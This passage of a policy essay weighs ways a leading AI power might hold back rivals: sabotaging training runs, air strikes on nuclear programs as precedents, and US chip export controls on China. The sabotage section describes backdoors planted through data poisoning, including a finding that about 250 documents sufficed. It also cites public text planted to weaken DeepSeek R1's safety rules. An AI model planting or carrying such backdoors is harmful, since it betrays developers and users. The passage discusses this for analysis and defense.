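Even an undiscovered weapon needs maintenance, as the ten versions in Fast16 show. Aanonsen describes a dispute over how much such limits constrain attackers. Lennart Maschmeyer, a security scholar, argues that an attacker must trade speed, intensity and control against one another, so a more destructive operation takes longer to prepare or is more likely to get out of hand. He later added secrecy to these trade-offs. Jason Healey, another scholar of cyber conflict, accepts that the trade-offs are real but thinks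 Maschmeyer underrates the cumulative effect of repeated operations, partly because states have not yet been willing to pursue the highest-stakes goals. Suppressing a rival's AI would be such a goal, so the modest record of past operations may understate what a state would try.

### Sabotaging a training run

A saboteur who gains access to an AI developer's systems could stop a training run, make the resulting model worse without anyone noticing, or plant a hidden behavior in a model that otherwise works well.

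Stopping a run is the crudest of these. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, because large clusters often break down on their own. If a developer saves one every six hours, a sudden halt destroys at most six hours of training. Repairs may take much longer, especially if the attacker has damaged equipment, but the developer knows at once that something is wrong.

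Silently degrading a training run is the closest equivalent to fast16. Small errors in the calculations or the data could leave the developer with a weaker model and no obvious fault to fix. The damage grows the longer the errors go unnoticed. Suppose corruption starts on day 20 of a 100-day run and the developer finds it on day 80. If the engineers can tell when it started, they can return to the checkpoint from day 20 and lose 60 days of training. Otherwise, they may have to restart the run.

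An attacker could also plant a hidden behavior in a rival's model. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a certain phrase, and then does what the attacker wants. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this subversion, as opposed to sabotage that lowers a model's performance. They also describe a more advanced form, in which a model would pursue the attacker's interests without a trigger, though they judge that current models lack the abilities for it. Subversion doesn't keep a rival from building a capable model, but it could give the attacker some control over that model or make it fail in a crisis. It might also leave the rival afraid to rely on any model it had trained.

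Most research on attacking training concerns this kind of hidden behavior. In data poisoning, the attacker slips harmful examples into a model's training data. Banerjee and Aarne report an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). The number of documents needed hardly changed with model size. Many people had assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain share of the data, which would make bigger models with more data harder to poison. A separate study of 24 models found that larger ones pick up harmful behavior from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than smaller ones.

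Poisoning may not require a break-in, because developers gather much of their training data from the public internet. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get around the model's safety rules.

The near-constant number of poisoned documents is good evidence of how easily an enemy could plant a backdoor, but very weak evidence of how easily it could hold back a rival's AI. Teaching a model one extra response to a rare trigger is a small change, which is presumably why so few examples suffice. Making a model worse at mathematics or programming in general means counteracting everything else in its training data. The claim that a few hundred documents can poison a model of any size is also an extrapolation, because leading models are much larger than 13 billion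 parameters.

### What the defenses can catch

Checkpoints limit the damage from an attack that the developer has noticed. To detect a silent one, the developer can rerun parts of the training on a second set of machines and compare the results. Suppose it divides a run into 1,000 segments and repeats 50 at random, which uses about 5% more compute. If the attacker has corrupted 50 segments, the developer has a 93% chance of repeating at least one of them. With only ten corrupted segments, the chance falls to 40%, but they will usually do less harm. The method works only if the second set of machines is clean, and fast16 defeated this kind of check by spreading to other machines. Large training runs also don't repeat exactly, because tiny rounding differences build up, so the developer has to decide how big a discrepancy is suspicious.

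Isolating a cluster from outside networks removes many ways to attack it, but Stuxnet still reached the isolated network at Natanz. People still have to bring in software, replacement parts and training data. Isolation also slows a rival's own research somewhat, because researchers cannot move files freely.

Developers can also test the finished model against predictions based on smaller models they trained first. A serious shortfall would stand out, so Banerjee and Aarne regard degraded performance as relatively easy to detect. A backdoor is much harder to find, because testers would have to hit on the trigger by chance. Banerjee and Aarne recommend screening the training data, examining the model's internal workings and monitoring its behavior in use, but consider all of these defenses significantly underdeveloped. They also doubt that states have much reason to sabotage AI yet, and expect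 this to change once AI becomes central to weapons development.

### Whether covert sabotage could last

The best argument that sabotage could last is that AI developers, like the operators at Natanz, are used to failure. Training runs go wrong without sabotage, and nobody can say exactly how good a model should be when nobody has trained one that large before. A rival that is already behind could blame a disappointing model on having fewer chips or less experience than the leader. The leader might also replace each lost method with a new one, particularly if its own AI systems became very good at finding flaws in software. If fast16 worked and its victims never found out, a patient attacker could hope to do the same again.

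But fast16's target was unusually vulnerable, because engineers who could not test a nuclear explosion had to rely on their simulations. An AI developer can test its model as soon as it is finished and compare the answers with those of publicly available foreign models. The attacker would also find it harder to tell whether its sabotage was working. Stuxnet's operators could read the IAEA's reports on Natanz, but no inspectors publish figures on a rival's training runs, so the attacker would need to keep spies or software inside the developer.

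A large state also has several AI developers with different code and clusters. Suppose a leader is secretly sabotaging five of them and each has a 20% chance of discovering it in a given year. The chance that none of them discovers it that year is 33% (0.8^5), and the first to find out can warn the others.

Sabotage would have a limited effect even if nobody ever discovered it. If a hidden fault doubled the compute a rival needed for any given model, better algorithms would make up the difference in two to eight months at the rates Barnett reports. If the fault stayed in place forever, the rival would keep advancing, but two to eight months behind where it would otherwise have been. That delay might be very valuable to a leading power that wants to stay ahead.

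To hold the rival below a fixed ceiling, the leader would have to make the sabotage more severe every year, as fast as algorithms improved. At the slowest of those rates, a threefold improvement each year, the rival's training would have to be 27 times less efficient after three years than it should be, and 243 times less efficient after five. Long before then, the rival's engineers would notice that they couldn't get methods to work that worked for everyone else.

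## Air strikes on nuclear programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran

Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. It did so under a policy of using force to stop hostile neighbors from acquiring nuclear weapons, which Israelis call the Begin Doctrine, after Prime Minister Menachem Begin. President Bush asked for the operation that became Stuxnet partly because he did not want to back an Israeli air strike on Iran. Israel made such a strike in June 2025, with American help, and a second war began on 28 February 2026.

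Bombs do far more damage than malware, but Iraq secretly rebuilt its nuclear program on a much larger scale after being bombed, and nobody outside Iran knows how much of Iran's program survives. Only Syria gave up after a single strike, and it was an unusually weak opponent.

### Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, later known as Osirak. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Iraq had wanted a different type of reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France did not supply it. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, still publicly described the purchase as the first step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

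In 1979, saboteurs, apparently Israeli, damaged the core of Iraq's Osirak reactor while it awaited shipment from France. Iranian jets bombed the reactor site in September 1980 but hit only secondary buildings. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had begun operating. Fields reports in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that the strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

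Even a sophisticated plutonium bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. The CIA estimated that the Osirak reactor could have produced 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis estimated 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. At those rates, Iraq would have needed between eight months and five years to make enough for one bomb, if nobody had interfered.

But French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports. According to Reiter, diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used up fuel faster than research did, and France could have stopped supplying it. Critics of the inspections replied that Iraq could shut inspectors out, as it had for a few months after the Iranian raid. Even then, some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

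### Iraq's hidden program

The strike destroyed the reactor but also ended the work of the foreigners who had been monitoring it. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned, and told him Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures are rough, because much of the evidence comes from former Iraqi scientists who contradict one another. But even if the later staff figure is three times too high, the program's staff would still have grown almost sixfold.

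Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and concluded that the strike set off a secret weapons program where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. Reiter dates the weapons program earlier and writes that Saddam ordered a bomb in December 1979. His source is the physicist Khidhir Hamza, whom several people familiar with the program accuse of exaggeration. If Saddam did give that order, little had come of it by the time of the strike in 1981.

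Iraq used the destruction of its Osirak reactor as cover. It stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was gone, which made the country look harmless. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their buildings, mask heat sources, and build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the structure standing for quick repair.

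The new program was big but badly run. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), Braut-Hegghammer describes scientists who spent days in meetings blaming each other for delays. In 1985 they promised Saddam a breakthrough by 1990, but by 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline. Saddam then handed the program to his son-in-law, who bought equipment in Germany and elsewhere, and work began to speed up. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. The physicist David Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. Braut-Hegghammer also thinks Iraq would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

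### Whether the delay was decisive

Defenders of the strike say a delay was all Israel needed. Kenneth Pollack, a former official of the US National Security Council, argued that the raid kept Saddam from having a bomb in time for either the Iran-Iraq War or the Gulf War, and that this was enough to stop him from ever getting one. Ephraim Kam of Tel Aviv University told the BBC, according to Israel National News, that without the strike Iraq would probably have had a weapon before it invaded Kuwait, and that the United States would then probably not have fought Iraq in 1991 or 2003. Amos Yadlin flew on the raid and ran Israeli military intelligence when Israel discovered the Syrian reactor. His *The Begin Doctrine* (2018) acknowledges that attacks on well-defended reactors can fail and lead to deaths, but with hindsight calls both Israeli decisions "clearly correct".

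This argument holds only if Osirak would have given Iraq a bomb by 1991. Reiter thinks it would not have, partly because Iraqi engineers had still not solved basic problems of weapon design by then. That point is weaker than it looks, since a government that already had plutonium might have pushed the design work harder. His stronger point is that Iraq could hardly have extracted the plutonium without its French suppliers noticing.

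Even if Pollack is right about the delay, it became permanent only because Saddam invaded Kuwait and gave a large coalition a reason to defeat him. Israel could not have planned on that in 1981. American analysts at the time expected the raid only to delay Iraq's program. The State Department's intelligence branch wrote in August 1981 that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have heightened its interest in a bomb, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). The CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) called the setback significant but judged that Iraq's long-range ambitions had probably not changed.

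### What ended Iraq's program

The coalition bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991, but it did not know about much of the program. Alaa Al-Tamimi, a former Iraqi nuclear official, said in a 2024 interview translated by MEMRI that the Americans failed to discover the secret program even during the war. United Nations inspectors found it afterwards, and its progress shocked them. They could search the country and dismantle what they found because Iraq had lost the war and the ceasefire required it to accept inspections. Sanctions meanwhile restricted what Iraq could import.

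Even this arrangement was fragile. Braut-Hegghammer writes that between 1991 and 2003, further air strikes were largely ineffectual, containment broke down, and regime change proved disastrous. When American-led forces occupied Iraq in 2003, they found no revived nuclear program. The inspectors had succeeded, but the American government had not believed it and had gone to war partly over weapons that no longer existed. A state that tries to suppress rivals' programs may therefore be harmed by false alarms as well as by real breakouts.

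### The Syrian reactor

In the summer of 2006, Israeli military intelligence noticed an isolated, well-hidden building near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, and suspected that it was a reactor built with North Korean help. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in September 2007. The Israeli military did not confirm the attack until March 2018 (Shalom and Mintzer, 2018, *Can Israel Still Count on the 'Begin Doctrine' to Stop Nuclear Threats?*). This silence probably made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate.

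Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. It had apparently put its whole effort into one above-ground building that lacked advanced air defenses, and it could not have replaced that building without foreign help. Braut-Hegghammer argued in a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that a state at such an early stage may decide that starting again is not worth it and may struggle to find suppliers. She later added that dictators like Assad weaken their own institutions to stay in power, and so cannot run complicated technical projects well. Civil war broke out in Syria less than four years after the strike, so nobody can tell whether Assad would eventually have tried again.

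Iraq in 1981 had also relied on one imported reactor, and never replaced it either. France declined to rebuild it, although Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay. In 1985 Iraq started work on a secret reactor, planning to use parts salvaged from the ruins of Osirak, but gave up in about 1988. But Iraq had the money and staff to try a different route to the bomb, and foreign companies were willing to sell it the equipment. Syria largely lacked these advantages, which probably mattered more than how many buildings Israel had to hit.

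### Iran since June 2025

Iran was a much harder target because it had learned from Osirak to disperse and conceal its sites. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) calls the twelve-day campaign that began on 13 June 2025 Israel's most complex and ambitious air offensive ever. According to BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War*, Israeli operatives had entered Iran months earlier to help sabotage its air defenses, and Israel destroyed or disabled more than 200 missile launchers. After the first day, Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2025) noted that the enrichment plant at Fordow, deep inside a mountain, was reportedly unharmed. It doubted that the United States would provide the bombs needed to reach the plant, but American aircraft attacked Fordow nine days later.

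The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Estimates of how long they set back Iran's program differed widely. Early intelligence reports put the delay at several months or at best a few years (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*, 2025). In July 2025, a Pentagon spokesman said one to two years, while Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said many years. The BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, thought Iran was unlikely ever to restart its program successfully.

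These estimates partly measure different things. Rebuilding an industry of thousands of centrifuges could take many years, but making one bomb from uranium that Iran has already enriched could take much less time. The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025. This material was enriched to up to 60%, and weapons grade is about 90%. Little work remains, because enriching natural uranium from 0.7% to 60% takes roughly 99% of the work needed to reach 90%. By the IAEA's measure, the stock would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

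Nobody outside Iran knows where that uranium is. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that as of September 2026 the IAEA could not establish its size, composition or location. Iran may also have somewhere to enrich it. On 12 June 2025 it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect the plant on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the attackers hit. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

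The attackers hit Iran's nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The first campaign had ended eight months earlier. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed an interim deal, and the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections of the enrichment sites were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). The inspections had not taken place by late November, and in the preceding quarter inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

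Iran cites the attacks as its reason for not granting inspectors access. In September it called routine inspections under continuous aggression "irrational", according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) from PressTV, Iran's state broadcaster. Grossi responded at the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports. The attackers now know less about Iran's uranium than they did before the strikes.

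Braut-Hegghammer warned in her 2011 brief that bombing a state as advanced as Iran could speed up its pursuit of a weapon. Iran is not known to have built one in the year and a half since the first strikes, which counts somewhat against that prediction. But Iran keeps inspectors out, so it could be closer to a weapon than it appears. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) argues that Iran had hoped its ability to build a bomb quickly would deter an attack, but that this strategy failed. Other states may conclude that it is dangerous to stop just short of a weapon.

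If the strikes set Iran's nuclear program back one to two years, as the Pentagon estimated, and every later campaign gained as much time, holding Iran back for fifty years would take 25 to 50 campaigns. Later campaigns might well gain less time, as Iran moved its facilities deeper underground and its enemies lost track of the targets.

### When a strike is enough

In a 2011 brief, Braut-Hegghammer counted only three attacks aimed narrowly at nuclear infrastructure: Osirak, the Syrian reactor, and the sabotage of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War. Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to*, relay her warning that Iraq's case was unique and cannot be used to predict what would happen elsewhere. The comparison below can therefore only suggest what a leading AI power would need to suppress rivals' programs.

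| | Iraq | Syria | Iran | Large nuclear-armed AI power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | One reactor, then many hidden sites | One known reactor | Several sites, some deep underground | Many data centers and chip plants |
| Source of replacements | Foreign suppliers | Foreign suppliers | Mainly its own industry | Mainly its own industry |
| Means of retaliation | Weak | Weak | Missiles, and attacks on Gulf data centers | Nuclear weapons |
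| Inspection or occupation afterwards | Both | An IAEA visit to the site in June 2008, then civil war | None at the bombed sites | Only with its consent |
| Result | Rebuilt in secret, then dismantled after defeat | Not known to have rebuilt | Unknown | No precedent |

A large state that makes its own AI chips would resemble Iran far more than Syria. It would have thousands of experts and would not depend on a foreign supplier that could refuse to replace its losses. To keep the state from rebuilding its data centers, an attacker would also have to destroy its chip industry, and do so again each time the industry was rebuilt.

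The risk of retaliation is an even bigger difference. Israel could accept that risk when it attacked Iran because it could destroy many of Iran's launchers and the missiles that got through carried conventional warheads. An attacker that destroyed 95% of a rival's nuclear missiles could still lose several cities to the rest.

The attacker could not count on inspections afterwards, either. Iraq let inspectors dismantle its program because it had lost a war, and a state with a surviving nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to be defeated so completely. The attacker would then have to guess what remained, as Israel and the United States do with Iran. Model weights are also easier to hide than uranium, because a developer can copy them before an attack.

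However, a delay may matter more in AI than it did in the nuclear cases. An Iraqi bomb in 1995 would have been about as dangerous as one in 1985, because Israel could not have made itself safe from it in those ten years. If AI progress is fast, the leader may be able to use a two-year delay to build much better defenses. That would be a reason to strike even with no hope of ending the rival's program, but the leader would need to be confident that two years were enough.

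## American chip controls on China since 2022

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to China since October 2022. This is the only sustained attempt by a leading AI power to deny a rival compute. After four years, China has far less compute than the United States, but its best models seem to be only months behind.

### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, designs its chips but has no factories. It sends the designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which builds the circuits on discs of silicon called wafers and cuts these into logic dies, the parts that do the calculating.

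TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines, which use light to project a pattern onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML builds machines that produce it. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, works with older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. To get fine detail from them, SMIC has to print each layer in several passes, which is slower, more expensive and riskier. According to *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

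A logic die sits idle unless data reaches it fast enough, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to it. The leading suppliers include Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. China's largest memory company, CXMT, has only begun to mass-produce HBM, and Chinese HBM is two generations behind the best.

Finally, a packaging plant mounts the logic dies and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a slice of silicon, which connects them through thousands of fine wires. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks CoWoS packaging, advanced logic wafers and HBM as the three critical components of the supply chain.

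A chipmaker needs all three. If it has a million good logic dies but memory for only 200,000 chips, it can finish only 200,000. The United States can therefore limit China's output by holding just one chokepoint. This makes chip controls harder to defeat than the attempt to corner the uranium supply, which failed once the Soviet Union found enough ore. The United States can enforce its rules on foreign companies because it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology.

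### Four years of changing rules

| Date | What the American government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Tightened and widened the chip controls |
| December 2024 | Added limits on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
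| April 2025 | Required a license for Nvidia's H20 chip |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Lifted the H20 restriction |
| January 2026 | Began to consider some advanced chip sales to China case by case |
| November 2026 | Required licenses for chips in overseas data centers that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

Most of these rules come from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits set in 2022. Nvidia responded to these early limits by designing the H20, a chip for China that complied with them. Chinese companies bought it in large numbers until the United States stopped sales in April 2025. When the United States allowed sales again in July, China restricted imports of the chip.

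The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) further eased restrictions on sales, ending the Bureau's presumption that it would refuse a license. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a company could send China at most half as many units of a chip as it shipped to American customers. The debate centered on Nvidia's H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) describes Beijing's response to the offer as lukewarm.

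Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could legally rent one in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November targets these rentals. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data center or several linked ones. An H100 scores roughly 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s, less than a tenth of the 10,000 chips at the bottom of Barnett's range for training a leading model.

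Data centers that already rent more than this to Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Because of smuggling, the rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for buyers with American parent companies. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this before, as quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

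Chinese companies may still be able to rent chips inside the United States. Tan explains that selling a chip to a company operating there is not an export, so the Bureau has few powers over who uses the chip remotely. The Remote Access Security Act would change this by treating remote access as an export. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but Anthropic noted in May that the Senate had not. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate. The act would allow the Bureau to restrict rentals but not require it to, so a later administration could choose not to. A House committee has also unanimously approved a bill against distillation.

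### How much compute China has

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) projects that China's compute in 2026 will be under 5% of America's. This ratio is lower probably partly because King counts the chips that each country's companies own, wherever they are.

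Individual data centers also show the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of that of the largest American data center. But 81,000 is still within Barnett's range for training a leading model.

Huawei designs China's best AI chips, the Ascend series, and increasingly relies on SMIC to make them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips. Because Nvidia's chips are also much faster, Huawei's output would provide less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's (880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million).

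Memory is the main limit on Huawei's chip production. Before the December 2024 controls took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and the remaining 510,000 or so will depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

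Chinese chips are also harder to use. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed to complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. This may be changing. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, another Chinese company, that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, poor software no longer rules out training large models on Chinese chips.

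### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The estimate combines indictments and news reports about chips that disappeared on their way to legitimate buyers with reports on how many dealers operate in China and how much they sell. The known cases alone total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, although courts have yet to rule on most of them. In the largest, prosecutors accuse employees of the server company Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

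Chip smuggling into China rose quickly to meet demand, roughly tripling from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. It also shows up in trade records. In those two years, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

But the true total is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top end, smugglers would have supplied most of China's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot enforce its rules without better information about who uses the chips.

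Renting chips is even faster than smuggling them, because they are already installed. According to Tan, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and a $1.2 billion deal gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 chips through a Japanese provider. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, trained their latest models in Southeast Asia. King estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could add more than 60% to China's total.

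The November rule threatens this supply. Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites people familiar with the matter. With yearly releases that each brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would advance at half its former speed and fall another six months behind its old schedule every year. The delay would be smaller if each release brought a larger improvement. The forecast also assumes a complete cutoff, which no earlier US rule has achieved.

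### Copying, efficiency and open publication

Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer benefit from chips it has never used. It can start as soon as the stronger model is on sale. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that Chinese developers were using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways.

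American companies can make distillation harder by detecting and blocking the accounts behind it. The Chinese developer Z.AI planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to a person who spoke to The Business Times. The new limits on overseas compute could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as suddenly squeezed by both the government and their American competitors. Anthropic says distillation still requires a minimum of compute. It also requires a better model to copy, so it helps a developer follow the leader rather than overtake it.

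Efficiency gains have no such limit. In the same month that it missed its release date, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. Anthropic argues that efficiency does not replace compute, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. That is a good reason to expect the leader to find more of these algorithms, but a rival can adopt a published method without repeating all the experiments behind it.

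Open publication spreads methods fastest, since a method is available to every developer the day it appears. Chinese developers have also published many of their models, which lets them build on one another's work. Epoch AI thinks these developers may be more willing than Western companies to share details of their models with Huawei, which would help Huawei improve its chips. According to Anthropic, however, Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models private.

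Domestic chip production is the slowest way around the controls, but also the hardest for the United States to stop. Smugglers can deliver chips within months, while a new memory plant or lithography machine takes years. Once the plant or machine works, however, China can run it without a foreign government's permission.

### How far behind China's models are

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, but called such estimates uncertain. Anthropic wants tighter controls, so it has reason both to emphasize that the lead is fragile and to praise what the controls have achieved. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* also measures the lead in months. It predicts that within months China will match Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments in April 2026.

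A lead of several months looks small next to the gap in compute. Distillation and overseas rentals explain part of the difference, but improvements in algorithms explain more. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as its rival, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given model by a factor of g every year. The rival can then train a model as good as the leader's present one after log R / log g years. The table uses the lowest and highest rates that Barnett reports.

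| Leader's advantage in compute | Delay if requirements fall 3-fold a year | Delay if they fall 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times (American and Chinese shares since 2022) | 21 months | 6 months |
| 25 times (Nvidia and Huawei in 2026) | 35 months | 9 months |
| 100 times (Nvidia and Huawei in 2028, Chinese HBM only) | 50 months | 13 months |

These figures are rough. They assume that the rival learns new methods as soon as the leader does and that the methods work equally well in smaller training runs. Both assumptions make the delay look too short. The figures also leave out growth in the rival's own compute, which makes the delay look too long. But each extra month of delay requires the leader to multiply its advantage again. Going from 7 times as much compute to 100 times as much adds only 7 to 29 months.

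By the same arithmetic, the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for is realistic if the United States closes most of the ways around the controls. Compute also limits how many copies of a model a country can run. A rival with a hundredth of the leader's chips might train an equally good model after a few years, but it could run far fewer copies, which would matter for its economy and armed forces.

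### What the controls cost

American companies lose sales under the controls. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban of April 2025. Part of the later loss is due to China's own decision to turn the H20 away after the ban ended.

The controls have also annoyed friendly governments. US partners and the chip industry protested the AI Diffusion Rule, and the Trump administration dropped it. Tan expects more friction over limits on renting chips, since countries such as Malaysia would lose customers and have to accept American rules inside their own data centers. Some might switch to Chinese chips, although China has few to spare now.

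China's strongest response so far came in 2025, after the United States extended its export controls to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms already under restriction. China, which was also angry about American tariffs, imposed sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic devices. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, and the American defense industry depends on them. The two governments then agreed to a one-year truce and suspended their new measures. Tan writes that the United States kept its access to rare earths partly by suspending the extended controls.

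China forced the United States to hold back one set of controls without using military force. It did not gain a veto over new controls, as the rule of November 2026 shows. Still, Rhodium Group thinks China is ready to retaliate again, and China could use its control of magnets, batteries and raw materials to disrupt American production of robots and vehicles. The United States would have to build up other sources of supply before it could tighten the controls without risking this disruption.

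If the United States stops Chinese developers from renting American cloud services, it slows them down but may also lose intelligence about them. American law allows the government to collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. Tan points out that Chinese developers who rent from these companies may therefore be giving American agencies a view of their work.

### Whether the controls speed up China's chip industry

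Many critics argue that export controls push China to make its own chips sooner. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and demanding customers. Epoch AI describes how such customers helped Nvidia by finding faults in its software, and thinks Huawei could benefit in the same way.

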